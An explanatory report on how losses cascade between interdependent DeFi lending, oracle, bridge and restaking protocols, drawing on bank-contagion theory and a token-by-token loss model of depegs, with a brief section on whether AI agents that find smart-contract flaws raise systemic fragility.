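# Modelling cascading losses when AI agents exploit interdependent financial protocols

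## How lending, oracle and bridge protocols depend on one another

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is a group of financial services that run on public blockchains without a bank or broker. People use it to trade, lend and borrow digital tokens and to move them between blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Some blockchains, most notably Ethereum, also store programs called smart contracts, which can hold tokens and pay them out when certain conditions are met. *Decentralized Finance* (Capponi, Iyengar and Sethuraman, 2023) explains that the blockchain enforces the terms, so no third party has to. A protocol is a financial service run by smart contracts.

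Anyone can write a contract that holds another protocol's tokens or reads its prices, usually without needing permission. A deposit receipt from one protocol can therefore serve as collateral for a loan in a second, and a fund can hold claims on the second without its savers knowing about the first. Developers like being able to build on existing protocols, but these links also mean that a failure in one protocol can cause losses for people who never used it.

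The usual measure of the sector's size is total value locked, the market value of the tokens that users have placed in protocols' contracts. It stood at $83.95 billion on 30 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026). Aave, the largest lending protocol, held $16.36 billion on 10 November and had $11.89 billion out in loans, according to EconoTimes' *Aave's Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026). These totals rise and fall with token prices even when nobody deposits or withdraws. Fortune reported in 2026 that Aave's total had dropped from nearly $45 billion in October 2025 to $12 billion, after a market downturn and a large hack elsewhere that affected its lending pools. *DeFi Lending* (Chiu and Danisman, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, compares Aave's main version on Ethereum, which had about $6 billion of loans in 2024, with five large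 American banks that averaged $886 billion each.

### One loan, step by step

A depositor sends tokens to a lending pool and gets a receipt token that earns interest. A borrower deposits tokens as collateral, which the protocol can sell if it no longer covers the loan, and then borrows other tokens from the pool. The interest rate rises as more of the pool is lent out. Borrowers are anonymous, so lenders can't check their credit or sue them, and the collateral must therefore be worth more than the loan.

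The loan-to-value ratio caps what a borrower can draw at the start, as a share of the collateral's value. The liquidation threshold, normally a little higher, is the share that the debt may reach before other people can force a sale of the collateral.

Capponi and colleagues give an example in which $150 of Ether, Ethereum's own currency, supports a debt of up to 100 DAI, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Suppose a pool lends 100 DAI on those terms. Once the debt reaches 80 percent of the collateral's value, anyone may act as a liquidator, repaying debt in exchange for collateral worth 5 percent more. This happens when the Ether falls to $125. In the simplest case, the liquidator repays all 100 DAI and receives $105 of Ether. The borrower keeps the other $20 of Ether and the 100 DAI they borrowed, so they lose $5 on top of the fall in price. The pool is repaid in full, so its depositors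 lose nothing.

If Ether falls so fast that the collateral is worth $90 before anyone acts, no liquidator will repay the $100 debt to get it, and neither will the borrower. The loan is now bad debt, meaning that more is owed than the collateral is worth, and depositors lose the missing $10. The same thing can happen without a crash if the collateral is hard to resell. Li and Xu (2026) calculate in *When the Peg Breaks* that a liquidation is profitable only if selling the seized tokens lowers their price by less than β/(1+β), where β is the liquidator's bonus. With a 5 percent bonus the limit is about 4.8 percent, which sales of a thinly traded token can easily exceed.

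Chiu and Danisman found no bad debt on Aave's main version on Ethereum in 2024, but that record depended on roughly accurate prices and on liquidators who could resell the collateral they took. Their claim that deposits there are never exposed to undercollateralised loans is therefore too strong. Aave itself prepares for bad debt by letting holders of its own token commit it to a reserve, and the protocol can take up to 30 percent of that reserve to cover losses from it. This reserve is junior capital, meaning money that people commit in advance to take losses before ordinary depositors do.

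### Prices and bridged tokens

That loan depended on the value of the Ether. A smart contract cannot look up a price outside its own blockchain, so it reads one from an oracle, a component that supplies asset prices to a protocol. Some oracles, such as Chainlink, gather reports from several outside providers. Others take the price from an exchange on the same blockchain, and that price can be temporarily wrong. Capponi and colleagues describe a case in which one trader pushed the price on two exchanges far from the price elsewhere. A lending platform that took its prices from those exchanges then lent against the distorted price.

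Many tokens are meant to hold a set value, such as one dollar or one unit of Ether. A token depegs when it falls below that value. Li and Xu distinguish two oracle rules for these tokens. Market pricing uses the token's trading price, so a brief dip can make a sound borrower lose their collateral. Fixed pricing always uses the intended value, which avoids that risk and needs no price feed. But when a depeg lasts, loans backed by the token still look fully covered, so liquidators cannot act and depositors are left with the losses.

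A token cannot move directly from one blockchain to another because each keeps its own ledger. A bridge instead locks the token on the first blockchain and issues a claim on it on the second. The holder can later return the claim to unlock the original. The claim is worth its face value only while the original stays locked and the claims do not exceed the locked assets. A thief can steal the locked assets, or a forged bridge message can release tokens to someone who handed over nothing in exchange, as happened in April 2026 with rsETH, a token from the protocol Kelp.

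A lending market that accepts a bridged token depends on the bridge to keep the token redeemable and on the oracle to mark the token down if the bridge fails. The market can lose money even if its own contract has no mistakes. Chitra, Schneider and Thogiti (2026), in *Bottlenecked*, note that after the rsETH failure, the service providers reported that their contracts were still working as designed. The token had lost its backing in one place, but lending markets elsewhere kept accepting it.

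### Pools, markets and vaults

Lending protocols differ in who shares a loss. Aave and Spark use shared pools, which spread bad debt on one kind of collateral across all depositors, including those who would never have lent against that collateral. Morpho, Euler and Silo use isolated markets, which confine the loss to the depositors of one market. Either design can include a supply cap, which limits how much of an asset a market accepts as collateral, but some markets have none.

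Few savers want to choose among dozens of isolated markets, so most use a vault, a fund whose manager spreads their money over several lending markets and sets a limit for each. One manager often runs several vaults. Vaults reconnect the isolated markets, because two markets that share no collateral may depend on the same vault for their deposits.

Isolation has other limits. *Axient* (2026), a design for a lending protocol, proves that if two pools share no cash, reserves, collateral accounts or guarantees, a loss recorded in one cannot reduce the recorded value of the other. The proof is sound but fairly narrow because, as the paper notes, two such pools can still fail together if both use the same stablecoin, oracle or blockchain.

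The last term is idle liquidity, meaning deposits that nobody has borrowed and that depositors can withdraw at once. When it reaches zero, depositors have to wait for a loan repayment or new deposits to withdraw their money.

### An invented chain of dependence

Suppose a bridge has locked $100 million of a token on one blockchain and issued claims for the same amount on another. On the second blockchain, depositors have put $50 million of dollar stablecoins into a shared lending pool. The pool accepts the bridged claims as collateral at a fixed price, up to a supply cap of $30 million, and lends at most 80 cents against each dollar of claims. Borrowers have pledged $25 million of claims and owe $18 million. Other borrowers owe $22 million against Ether. The remaining $10 million has not been lent.

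Then someone steals everything in the bridge. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that none of it is recovered and the claims are worth nothing.

The oracle still values each claim at a dollar, so the pool's books show no loss. The borrowers who owe $18 million have no reason to repay, because they would only get worthless claims back. The pool also keeps lending. Its cap leaves room for another $5 million of claims, and borrowers deposit these to take out $4 million more, at 80 cents per dollar of claims. The bad debt is now $22 million, and the pool has $6 million of idle money left.

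The people who deposited dollars bear all of that loss. They never held the bridged token and may not have known that the pool accepted it. An equal split would cost them 44 cents per dollar, but the first depositors to leave can withdraw the last $6 million at full value, which increases the loss for the rest. Li and Xu give the loss per dollar for those who stay as U/(T − I), where U is the loss that the pool has not yet written off, T is total deposits and I is idle liquidity. Here it is 22/(50 − 6), or 50 cents per dollar.

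The losses can spread a step further. Suppose a vault with $20 million of savings has $5 million in this pool and does not withdraw in time. The vault loses $2.5 million, so its savers lose an eighth of their savings because of a bridge two steps removed from anything they chose.

Market pricing would have prevented the loss of the extra $4 million, but probably not the $18 million, because liquidators have no time to act when a token loses all its backing at once. Without a supply cap, all $10 million of idle money could have been lost. If the loans against bridged claims had been in an isolated market, the depositors behind the Ether loans would have kept their money, but a smaller group would have lost most of theirs.

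Researchers represent such chains as an exposure network, a graph whose nodes are protocols and whose links show how much one protocol can lose if another fails. The theft at the bridge is the first failure and causes the others.

### What "cascade" can mean

Writers on DeFi use "dependence" to mean at least three different things, so their estimates of damage are hard to compare unless you know which meaning each writer intends.

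Lost principal is the simplest kind of loss. In the invented chain, it is the $22 million that depositors lent and will not get back. This loss can pass from a pool to a vault, and from the vault to its savers, but the total does not grow, because each holder bears a share of the same $22 million.

Frozen withdrawals work differently from bad debt. Once the $6 million of idle money has gone, the remaining depositors cannot withdraw, including those whose dollars fund sound Ether loans. The vault cannot withdraw its $5 million either. When its savers ask for their money, it pays them by withdrawing from the other markets it lends to, and those markets may also run out of idle money. Interest rates then climb for borrowers there, even though they have no connection to the bridge. On Morpho the rate can settle at 800 percent a year, which doubles a debt in about a month. Li and Xu trace this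 route from market to vault to market. They find that the frozen sum can exceed the bad debt that set it off, and that the freeze stops spreading where a market has enough idle money to meet withdrawals. If the collateral in those other markets is sound, the freeze ends when borrowers repay. Because the harm is delay and extra interest, Li and Xu measure the freeze in dollar-days, so $1 million withheld for ten days counts as 10 million dollar-days. That figure should not be added to the lost principal, since it measures delayed access to money rather than money lost.

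When liquidators sell the collateral they seize, the price falls, and the lower price brings more loans to their liquidation thresholds. The same spiral occurs in traditional finance, where it is called a fire sale. Aufiero, Bartolucci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* that it can run faster in DeFi, because contracts sell automatically, with no one able to hold off, and no central bank stands ready to lend. When the stablecoin UST collapsed in May 2022, liquidations on the lending protocol MakerDAO rose from about $400,000 on 10 May to $9.51 million the next day and $15.28 million the day after, according to Capponi and colleagues.

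It is less clear how much those sales then move prices. Capponi and colleagues blame a one-day fall of up to 50 percent in Ether's price on MakerDAO's liquidations of a little over $10 million of Ether on 12 March 2020. That is hard to believe, since stock markets around the world were crashing on the same day. They also cite stronger evidence from Lehar and Parlour, who found that liquidations on two large lending protocols had both temporary and lasting effects on exchange prices. Chiu and Danisman, who studied Aave from 2023 to 2025, also saw liquidations arrive in waves but found little effect on the wider market. Borrowers lost 10 to 30 percent of the value liquidated.

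These effects need not occur together. The invented chain has lost principal and a freeze, but no forced sales of the bridged token under fixed pricing.

### The question about AI

AI agents are language models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own. In controlled tests, they can now find exploitable flaws in smart contracts. Does cheap automated discovery make the linked system of lending, oracle and bridge protocols more fragile, or only add separate thefts?

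In the invented chain, the $22 million loss followed from the outstanding loans, the pricing rule and the supply cap, so a human thief who found the bridge flaw would have caused the same loss as an AI agent. Making flaws easier to find first changes the number of initial failures. That number could fall rather than rise if defenders use the same tools to repair flaws. If there are extra failures and they hit protocols that little else depends on, the total damage grows roughly in step with their number. It could grow faster if they hit the few bridges and tokens that many pools accept, or if several came so close together that the same idle liquidity had to absorb them all.

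## Theory: how losses spread through financial networks

Researchers have long studied whether damage from bank failures grows in proportion to the number of failures or faster, and much of the answer used in DeFi models comes from that work. The simplest bank model only calculates who bears a given loss. A cascade costs more than the failure that started it only if something adds to the loss as it spreads, such as a default that destroys value or a forced sale that lowers prices.

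### Who bears a shortfall

When firms owe each other money, what each can pay depends on what it receives from the others. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solved this problem with three rules from bankruptcy law. A firm never pays out more than it has. Its owners keep nothing until it has paid its debts. If it can't pay in full, all its creditors receive the same fraction of their claims. Together these rules mean that firm i pays

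pᵢ = min(Dᵢ, eᵢ + rᵢ),

where Dᵢ is its total debt, eᵢ is its own money and rᵢ is what other firms pay it. Because rᵢ depends on the other firms' payments, the equations have to hold for all firms at once. A set of payments that satisfies them is a clearing payment vector.

Suppose A owes B 100 but holds only 60, while B holds 10 and owes C 80. A pays its 60. B now has 70 and pays all of it to C, which is still owed 10. If A had paid in full, B would have had 110 against debts of 80, so B's capital was 30. That capital absorbed 30 of A's shortfall of 40, and only the last 10 reached C. B's owners and C together lose 40, the amount A failed to pay. Adding up the unpaid debts, 40 from A and 10 from B, gives 50, which counts C's loss of 10 twice.

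For a larger network, Eisenberg and Noe first assume that every firm receives all it is owed and look for firms that still could not pay their own debts. They then recalculate with those firms' reduced payments and repeat until no new firm defaults, which takes at most as many rounds as there are firms. In the example, A defaults in the first round and B in the second. The later a firm defaults, the more other firms' defaults contributed to its failure.

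Debts can also run in a circle. In a 1999 draft of their paper (filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by Bleicher (2010) in *Meeting with Bloomberg LP*), Eisenberg and Noe work through an example of four firms with a combined outside income of 1.00. Three of the firms default, and the owners of the fourth receive the whole 1.00. Clearing redistributes wealth without creating or destroying any. Eisenberg and Noe also warn that the summed asset values of closely linked firms can mislead, because they include the firms' claims on one another. Total value locked has the same weakness when one protocol holds another's tokens.

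A circle of debts can leave the amount each firm pays undetermined. If two firms owe each other 1.00 and have no other money, the rules allow both to pay in full or neither to pay anything. If one firm is given a cent, full payment is the only outcome, because the cent can circulate until both debts are paid. A later paper with the same main title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), adopts the convention that nobody pays when no firm has outside money, and proves that every system then has exactly one clearing vector.

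### Small shocks and large ones

Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, studied how far a failure spreads when banks lend to each other at random. In their simulations, each of 1,000 banks has 20 percent of its assets in loans to other banks, spread evenly over its debtors, and capital worth 4 percent of its assets. When a debtor fails, the bank loses everything it lent to that debtor. A bank with four debtors therefore loses 5 percent of its assets when one of them fails, which is more than its capital, so it fails too. A bank with ten debtors loses 2 percent and survives, but if three of its debtors fail, it loses 6 percent and fails.

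A failure can sweep through a banking network only if each vulnerable bank it reaches leads, on average, to more than one other vulnerable bank. Failures soon run out of creditors to hit when banks have very few links, and they rarely spread when banks have very many, because most can absorb the loss of one debtor. In simulations by Gai and Kapadia (2010, Bank of England version), contagion was most frequent between these extremes, breaking out about 80 percent of the time when banks had three or four debtors on average. For any average above eight, it broke out in at most five of 1,000 simulations, but each time it did, every bank failed. Gai and Kapadia call such a system "robust-yet-fragile" because it can survive many large shocks and then collapse after one that looked no different beforehand.

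Some of this severity comes from assuming that failed banks repay nothing, whereas A in the earlier example still paid 60. When Gai and Kapadia let failed banks repay part of their debts, contagion became less likely, but the general pattern remained.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, allow partial repayment throughout and give a precise condition for when dense links become harmful. In their model, n banks all lend and borrow the same total amount. Each normally earns a and owes v to outside creditors, such as depositors, who are repaid before other banks, so it has a − v to spare. One bank then loses ε. If the banks' debts to each other are large enough, the effect of dense links depends on whether ε is smaller or larger than n(a − v), the spare money of the whole system.

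Suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of 3, or 30 in total, and one of them loses 20. It absorbs 3 and fails to pay 17 to its creditors. If it owes the other nine banks equally, each loses about 1.9 and survives. If the banks form a ring, in which each owes everything to the next, the second bank loses the whole 17, absorbs 3 and passes on 14. The loss shrinks by 3 at each bank, so five banks fail after the first, and the next one absorbs the remaining 2.

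If the bank instead loses 40, the loss is more than the system can absorb. With dense links, all ten banks fail and the first bank's depositors lose the remaining 10. If the banks had formed two separate groups of five, only the group with the loss would have failed. The total loss would still be 40, but 15 of it would shift from the owners of the surviving banks to the first bank's depositors, who would then lose 25. Separation helps because it prevents five defaults, and in this model each defaulting bank has to abandon a long-term project and its future income.

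When several banks suffer equal losses at the same time, the threshold for each loss is n(a − v) divided by the number of banks hit. In the dense network, two simultaneous losses of 20 exceed the 30 available and every bank fails, although either loss alone would be harmless. Exploits that happen close together could therefore do more damage than the same exploits spread over a year, provided the spare money recovers in between.

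### Losses without a direct link

Falling prices can hurt institutions that never lent to the one that failed. Gai and Kapadia add this effect to their model by assuming that each failed bank sells all its assets except its loans to other banks. Every surviving bank must then value its own holdings at the new price. Gai and Kapadia set that price at e^(−αx), where x is the share of the system's assets sold, and choose α so that selling a tenth of the assets lowers the price by 10 percent.

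These assets make up 80 percent of each bank's balance sheet, so a price fall of 5 percent costs a bank 4 percent of its total assets, which is all its capital. On those figures, selling just under 5 percent of the system's assets is enough to make every bank insolvent, even with no loans between them. Gai and Kapadia found that price effects widened the range of networks in which contagion was possible and increased the number of failures. Both increases were modest, partly because contagion in their model was already severe without price effects.

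They assume that banks sell assets only after failing, and say that this probably understates the problem. Lending protocols sell earlier, at the liquidation threshold. These sales can push other borrowers to their own thresholds, but selling early also gives lenders a margin. With a threshold of 80 percent and a liquidator's bonus of 5 percent, the collateral would have to lose another 16 percent of its value before it failed to cover the debt and the bonus.

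### When one stake secures several services

Ethereum relies on validators, operators who check transactions and post Ether as a guarantee, which the blockchain can confiscate if they break certain rules. Restaking lets the same Ether guarantee other services, such as data storage, in return for extra income. Sevim and Torres (2026), in *Financial Dynamics and Interconnected Risk of Liquid Restaking*, report that restaking protocols held over $28 billion in October 2025. Some of these protocols issue receipts for restaked Ether, and people can trade these receipts or use them elsewhere in DeFi. One such receipt, Kelp's rsETH, circulated on 16 blockchains at the time.

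Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, studied how much a sudden loss of stake can grow. In their model, validators attack a set of services if they control enough of the stake behind each one and would gain more from the attack than they forfeit in stake. A software error that wipes out some stake can make a previously unprofitable attack profitable. The attackers then forfeit their stake, which may expose other services to attack.

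Their bound depends on a buffer, γ. Suppose that every group of validators able to corrupt any set of services has at least 1 + γ times as much stake as it could gain. If a fraction ψ of all stake then disappears, the total loss, including all the attacks that follow, stays below

(1 + 1/γ)ψ.

With a buffer of 10 percent, an initial loss of 0.1 percent can lead to a total loss of at most 1.1 percent. This maximum falls to 0.3 percent with a buffer of 50 percent and rises to 10.1 percent with a buffer of 1 percent.

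To prove the bound, let D be the stake that disappears, B the stake of the validators who then attack, and G their gain. The attack is profitable, so G is greater than B. Before the loss, the holders of D and B together could have carried out the same attack, so the buffer guarantees that (1 + γ)G is no more than B + D. Then (1 + γ)B is less than B + D, so B is less than D/γ. Adding the initial loss D gives the bound. The bound also holds for a long chain of attacks, because Durvasula and Roughgarden show that one combined attack could replace the chain.

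Without a buffer, there is no useful limit on how far an initial loss can spread. Suppose two validators with stakes of 1 and 99 secure a service, and attackers who control all the stake behind it can steal 100. An attack would cost the validators 100 and gain them 100, so they have no reason to try. If the small validator loses its stake to a software error, the other controls all the remaining stake and can give up 99 to gain 100. An initial loss of 1 percent then leads to the loss of all the stake.

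Checking each service separately can hide the problem. Suppose three validators each have a stake of 1, and each pair secures one of three services. Attacking any one service would yield 1, less than the stake of 2 behind it, so each service looks safe. But attacking all three would yield 3, which equals the total stake. If one validator disappears, the remaining two can attack all three services, gaining 3 for a stake of 2.

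The buffer must therefore hold for every possible combination, which is hard to check in a large network. Durvasula and Roughgarden offer a stricter test that is easy to run. It takes the potential gain from attacking each service, adjusts it for the share of stake the attack needs, and divides it among the service's validators in proportion to their stakes. The network passes if no validator's total, with the buffer added, exceeds its stake.

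*How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) notes that a service's safety still depends on other services, because the condition covers any number of them. Durvasula and Roughgarden also prove a local version for a group of services. It protects only the validators who work for that group alone, and it rules out attacks that include participants who add nothing to the profit. In effect, the group has to assume that all the stake it shares with outsiders could be used to attack it.

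The model also assumes that attackers lose their whole stake and that someone can estimate what they would gain. Neither assumption holds for most thefts from DeFi protocols. A thief who forges a bridge message or steals a key has no stake to lose, so a buffer of this kind doesn't deter them. The bound therefore doesn't cover the rsETH failure of April 2026, even though rsETH is a restaking token. It also doesn't apply to ordinary loans. Durvasula and Roughgarden's buffer compares the cost of an attack with its gain, so a pool with $125 of collateral behind every $100 of debt does not have a 25 percent buffer in their sense.

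### From banks to protocols

The bank models deal mostly with unsecured loans, where a borrower's failure causes the lender an immediate loss. A DeFi borrower's failure costs the lender nothing as long as the collateral covers the debt, so most links in an exposure network carry no loss most of the time. When the collateral fails, all the loans against it go bad together. Lending to many borrowers protected the banks in Gai and Kapadia's model, but it does not help a lender whose borrowers all pledged the same failed token. Gai and Kapadia's assumption that creditors recover nothing is harsh for banks but about right for a token that has lost all its backing, which is where Li and Xu's model starts.

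Eisenberg and Noe's clearing rule needs a small change here because an anonymous borrower can default on a loan whatever else they own, so they effectively pay the smaller of the debt and the collateral's value. The modified rule still gives the correct total loss, but it can get each creditor's share wrong. It repays all creditors the same fraction of what they are owed, whereas the first depositors to leave a lending pool lose nothing.

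Automatic execution also undermines the assumption that loans stay fixed during a crisis. Gai and Kapadia make this assumption because they expect banks to have no time to react. But a smart contract can keep making new loans after the first failure, as the pool in the invented chain did. A model that freezes every exposure at the first failure will miss the losses on those new loans.

None of these models includes a rescuer, so in this respect they describe protocols, which have no central bank, better than they describe banks. Aufiero and colleagues argue that official intervention and built-in safeguards make cascading defaults rare in traditional finance, though the prospect of rescue also tempts institutions to take more risk. The rarity of bank contagion is therefore weak evidence that protocols are safe. The lack of a court is a bigger problem for the theory than the lack of a central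 bank, because the models' clearing rules come from bankruptcy law. A protocol has only the rules in its code and whatever its managers or token holders agree to do afterwards.

The result on dense networks is the hardest to apply to protocols. It relies on banks having capital that absorbs losses up to a point, after which they default. B absorbed 30 in the example because its owners take losses before its creditors do. A lending pool or vault usually has no such owners, except where someone has committed junior capital. When a vault loses 10 percent of its assets, its savers lose 10 percent, and no threshold triggers a default. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when effects pass through a network proportionally, a ring is as stable as any other regular pattern of links. Lost principal in vaults should therefore spread without the sudden collapse they find for banks.

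Withdrawals reach a breaking point when idle liquidity runs out. By analogy with the bank result, it seems reasonable to expect that vaults drawing on many markets can easily meet a modest wave of withdrawals, but that the same links spread a freeze when the wave exceeds the idle liquidity the vaults can reach. The bank theorem does not prove this.

### Random and chosen failures

Gai and Kapadia's probabilities of contagion assume that the first bank to fail is picked at random, so they don't apply when a thief picks the target. For some types of network, contagion broke out at most five times in 1,000 simulations, each with a new network and a random bank. This could mean that about five networks in 1,000 were so fragile that any bank's failure would have destroyed them, or that every network contained about five banks, out of 1,000, whose individual failure would have destroyed it. In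 the second case, someone who knew the network could bring it down every time.

The difference between random and targeted failures is larger in real interbank networks. According to Aufiero and colleagues, these networks have a few highly connected hubs and many banks with few links. A random failure will usually hit a poorly connected bank, while a targeted one can hit a hub.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure both the average and the worst outcome over all the banks that might suffer the loss. On both measures, dense networks do best against small shocks and fail completely after large ones, so the result holds whether or not the first failure is random. They define the "harmonic distance" from one bank to another as the average number of steps a random walk takes to get there, where each step goes from a bank to one of its debtors with a probability proportional to the size of the debt.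 After a large enough shock, every bank within a certain distance of the bank that was hit defaults, so the most dangerous bank is the one closest to all the others. Standard measures of importance in a network can identify the wrong bank.

Durvasula and Roughgarden's bound holds regardless of which stake is lost first, so it still applies when an adversary chooses the failure. An adversary who can destroy 0.1 percent of the stake cannot push losses above the bound by choosing which stake to destroy.

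Most thieves, however, want money and need a flaw they can exploit, so the protocol they target may not be the one whose failure would harm the most others. The damage from such thefts is likely to fall between the average over random failures and the worst case. How close it comes to the worst case depends largely on whether the protocols that hold the most money are also the ones that many others rely on.

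## A loss model for a token that loses its backing

Models of bank contagion start from a list of who owes what to whom. Nobody keeps such a list for a token, so Li and Xu build one from public blockchain records, one token at a time. They calculate how much each party can lose at a given price, add up the worst-case losses before anything has gone wrong, and compare the total with real depegs between August 2023 and August 2026.

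### Where the losses can land

Each token's "integration graph" is an exposure network with the token at the centre. Anyone who holds the token loses 1 − p per unit when its price falls from a promised $1 to p. Five kinds of link can spread the losses to other people.

| Link | Who can lose | Loss when the price falls to p |
|---|---|---|
| A lending market accepts the token as collateral | The market's depositors and borrowers | Depends on the pricing rule |
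| A vault lends to such a market | The vault's savers | The vault's share of that market's loss |
| An automated exchange trades the token | People who supply the exchange with tokens | Between 1 − √p and 1 − p per dollar supplied |
| A fund or another token holds it in reserve | Holders of the fund or the other token | s(1 − p) per dollar, where s is its share of the reserves |
| One manager runs several vaults | Savers in the manager's other vaults | No direct loss, but savers may rush to withdraw |

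An automated exchange is a smart contract that holds two tokens and trades between them at a price based on its balances. Exchanges built for stablecoins keep buying a falling token at close to its promised price until they run out of the other token. The people who supplied the tokens are then left with mostly the fallen token. If the fallen token's price halves, they lose between 29 and 50 cents per dollar, depending on how closely the exchange sticks to the promised price.

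Through the reserve link, one token's failure can start the process again in a second token. In November 2025, Stream's token xUSD failed after an outside manager lost part of its reserves. According to *DeFi's Contagion Loop*, a commentary by the risk-management firm Chaos Labs, about 65 percent of the backing of another token, Elixir's deUSD, was exposure to Stream. If that exposure had lost half its value, deUSD's holders would have lost about 33 cents per dollar under the formula. In reality, deUSD also collapsed.

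Li and Xu include the fifth link, although no money moves along it, because savers who hear that their manager has money stuck in one vault may also withdraw from the manager's other vaults.

The losses also differ in what happens to the money. When reserves disappear, the value is gone for everyone who relied on them. A saver who sells in a panic also loses money, but the buyer gains it if the price recovers. Li and Xu count both kinds of loss, so their totals measure harm to the people who lost money and can exceed the wealth destroyed.

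### What lenders lose under each pricing rule

Under fixed pricing, people can borrow against a fallen token at its old value and not repay. The lenders are left with collateral that sells for p. Let q be the oracle price and λ the liquidation threshold, so that each token supports at most λq of debt. The lenders' worst loss per dollar deposited is then

1 − p/(λq),

or zero if p is at least λq. Take a token that has fallen to 50 cents while the oracle still values it at $1, with a threshold of 86 percent. Each token supports 86 cents of debt and brings in 50 cents, so the lenders lose 36 of every 86 cents, or about 42 cents per dollar.

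The formula applies to every dollar in the market, including dollars that nobody had borrowed when the token fell, because the market keeps lending until it reaches its supply cap or runs out of money. That money includes whatever vaults can move into the market.

Market pricing gives liquidators a chance to act. If a borrower owes the full 86 cents per token and the liquidation penalty β is 5 percent, liquidation can begin as soon as the token dips below $1. Depositors lose nothing if liquidators finish while the price is still above 90.3 cents, which covers the debt and the penalty.

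If they can't, because of a sudden fall, a thin market or a congested blockchain, the worst loss per dollar deposited is

u[1 − p/((1 + β)λ)],

where u is the share of deposits lent out and the promised price is 1. At 50 cents, a liquidator entitled to the penalty repays only 47.6 cents of debt in exchange for a whole token. That leaves 38.4 of the 86 cents unpaid, or about 45 cents per dollar lent. If borrowers hold 90 percent of the deposits, the loss is about 40 cents per dollar deposited.

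The two worst cases are only 2 cents apart because so little of the deposited money was idle. If borrowers held half the deposits, the worst loss would drop to 22 cents under market pricing but stay at 42 cents under fixed pricing.

Market pricing protects lenders at borrowers' expense. If the token falls to 95 cents, a liquidator repays the whole 86-cent debt, and the token then returns to $1, the borrower loses 9 cents of a 14-cent stake. Under fixed pricing, the same borrower would have lost nothing.

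### Comparing the rules in practice

Real depegs show both kinds of damage. In March 2023, the stablecoin USDC fell to about 88 cents in a panic, although its reserves were intact. Aave's oracle tracked the fall, so liquidators took borrowers' collateral at the depressed price, and the bad debt came to only about $300,000. Three years later, someone used a stolen key to create unbacked units of the stablecoin USR. Lending markets kept valuing USR at its promised price, so liquidators could not act, and depositors lost $8.55 million.

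Supporters of fixed pricing often point to 10 October 2025, when the stablecoin USDe briefly fell to 65 cents on the exchange Binance but kept its peg elsewhere. The price stayed down for a few hours because Binance's oracle used the exchange's own prices, according to *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog that cites the news site CoinDesk. Aave ignored the fall because it valued USDe at the same price as USDT, a larger stablecoin. *When Pricing Breaks* (2025), by LlamaRisk, a risk adviser to Aave, credits this choice with preventing what could have been billions of dollars of liquidations.

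That credit looks too generous. LlamaRisk also reports that the price from the oracle provider Chainlink moved by at most 0.65 percent and that Aave would most likely have been safe using it. The harm on Binance came from taking the price from one thin market. A price feed covering more markets would probably have protected Aave's borrowers too, and it would also have fallen if USDe had really lost its reserves. LlamaRisk warns that a permanent depeg could have severe consequences for lending platforms that keep the price fixed.

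A third rule values a token at what its reserves are reported to be worth. *No Country for Old Prices*, in which the vault manager Steakhouse Financial introduces its own oracle, groups this rule with fixed pricing because neither responds when buyers disappear. Steakhouse's oracle starts with a stable price and can switch to a market price. In one example, it switches only if the two prices differ by more than 0.75 percent, someone files a formal challenge, and the gap then lasts another 16 hours. This delay filters out a brief dip like the one in USDe, but it would have been too slow for USR, because borrowers took $9.07 million from lending markets on the day the token failed.

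When someone creates unbacked tokens, the choice of rule may not affect how much money leaves. The market price equals the promised price until traders learn of the new tokens, so both rules allow the same loans until then. Li and Xu's worst case for this kind of failure therefore includes every market that accepts the token, whichever rule it uses.

### Who is left with the loss

The formulas give an average loss per dollar, but depositors who withdraw early shift their share of the loss onto those who stay, as in the invented chain. Suppose a vault has deposits T of $100 million, with 24 percent of them in the fixed-price market above. At a loss of 42 cents per dollar in that market, the vault's loss U is about $10 million. Its other markets have idle liquidity I of $40 million that it can withdraw at once.

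Until the vault writes off the loss, savers can withdraw that $40 million at full value. Those who remain then have claims of $60 million and bear the entire $10 million loss. They lose U/(T − I), or 16.7 percent, instead of the average of 10 percent, so each saver has a reason to withdraw before the others.

Those withdrawals can also freeze markets that never accepted the fallen token. Suppose the vault's other $76 million is split equally between two sound markets, each with $20 million of idle money. The vault can't withdraw from the damaged market, so for every dollar its savers take out, it draws 50 cents from each sound market. After $40 million of withdrawals, neither has any idle money left. Other vaults that lend to those two markets then can't withdraw from them, and must draw on their other holdings if their savers start to leave. Each step usually moves less money than the one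 before, because a vault has only some of its deposits in the next market.

Li and Xu checked this sequence against the failure of msUSD in June 2026, when the firm that vouched for the token's reserves stopped doing so. Lenders emptied the main msUSD market 70 hours before the token's price fell. Within 48 hours of the fall, two more markets ran out of idle money. One depended on the same vault as the msUSD market, and the other had never held msUSD and was linked to it only through a shared manager. In an unrelated comparison market, idle money never fell below 10 percent of deposits.

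Only one of that manager's vaults had lent against msUSD, but all of them lost deposits, and their combined deposits fell 65 percent within ten days. The timing fits the model well, but this is one event with one comparison market, and savers may have had other reasons to distrust the manager. Even so, a map of who lent money to whom would have missed part of the run.

Li and Xu measured freezes for 14 events. Nine had at least one frozen market, and the withheld deposits came to about 6.5 billion dollar-days. The USR failure accounts for 85 percent of that figure but cost lenders less than $9 million, so a small amount of bad debt can evidently block a great deal of money for a long time.

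### Three years of depegs

To find out how often tokens fail, Li and Xu examined 347 stablecoins and other pegged tokens whose value had ever exceeded $10 million. They counted a token as depegged if it traded at least 3 percent below its promised value for six hours. By that test, 34 tokens depegged in three years, with a combined peak value of $10.15 billion.

In a separate search of 15,081 lending markets on eight protocols, Li and Xu looked for oracle prices that stayed at least 8 percent above the trading price for a day in a market that also showed signs of stress. They found 15 such events, with losses totaling $686.8 million. Lenders who had never held the token bore 66 percent of the losses, holders 27 percent, borrowers 5 percent, and people who had supplied tokens to automated exchanges 2 percent.

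Five events, reconstructed in detail, account for $618.1 million of the total. The last column below gives the most each failure could have cost, computed from blockchain records from before it began.

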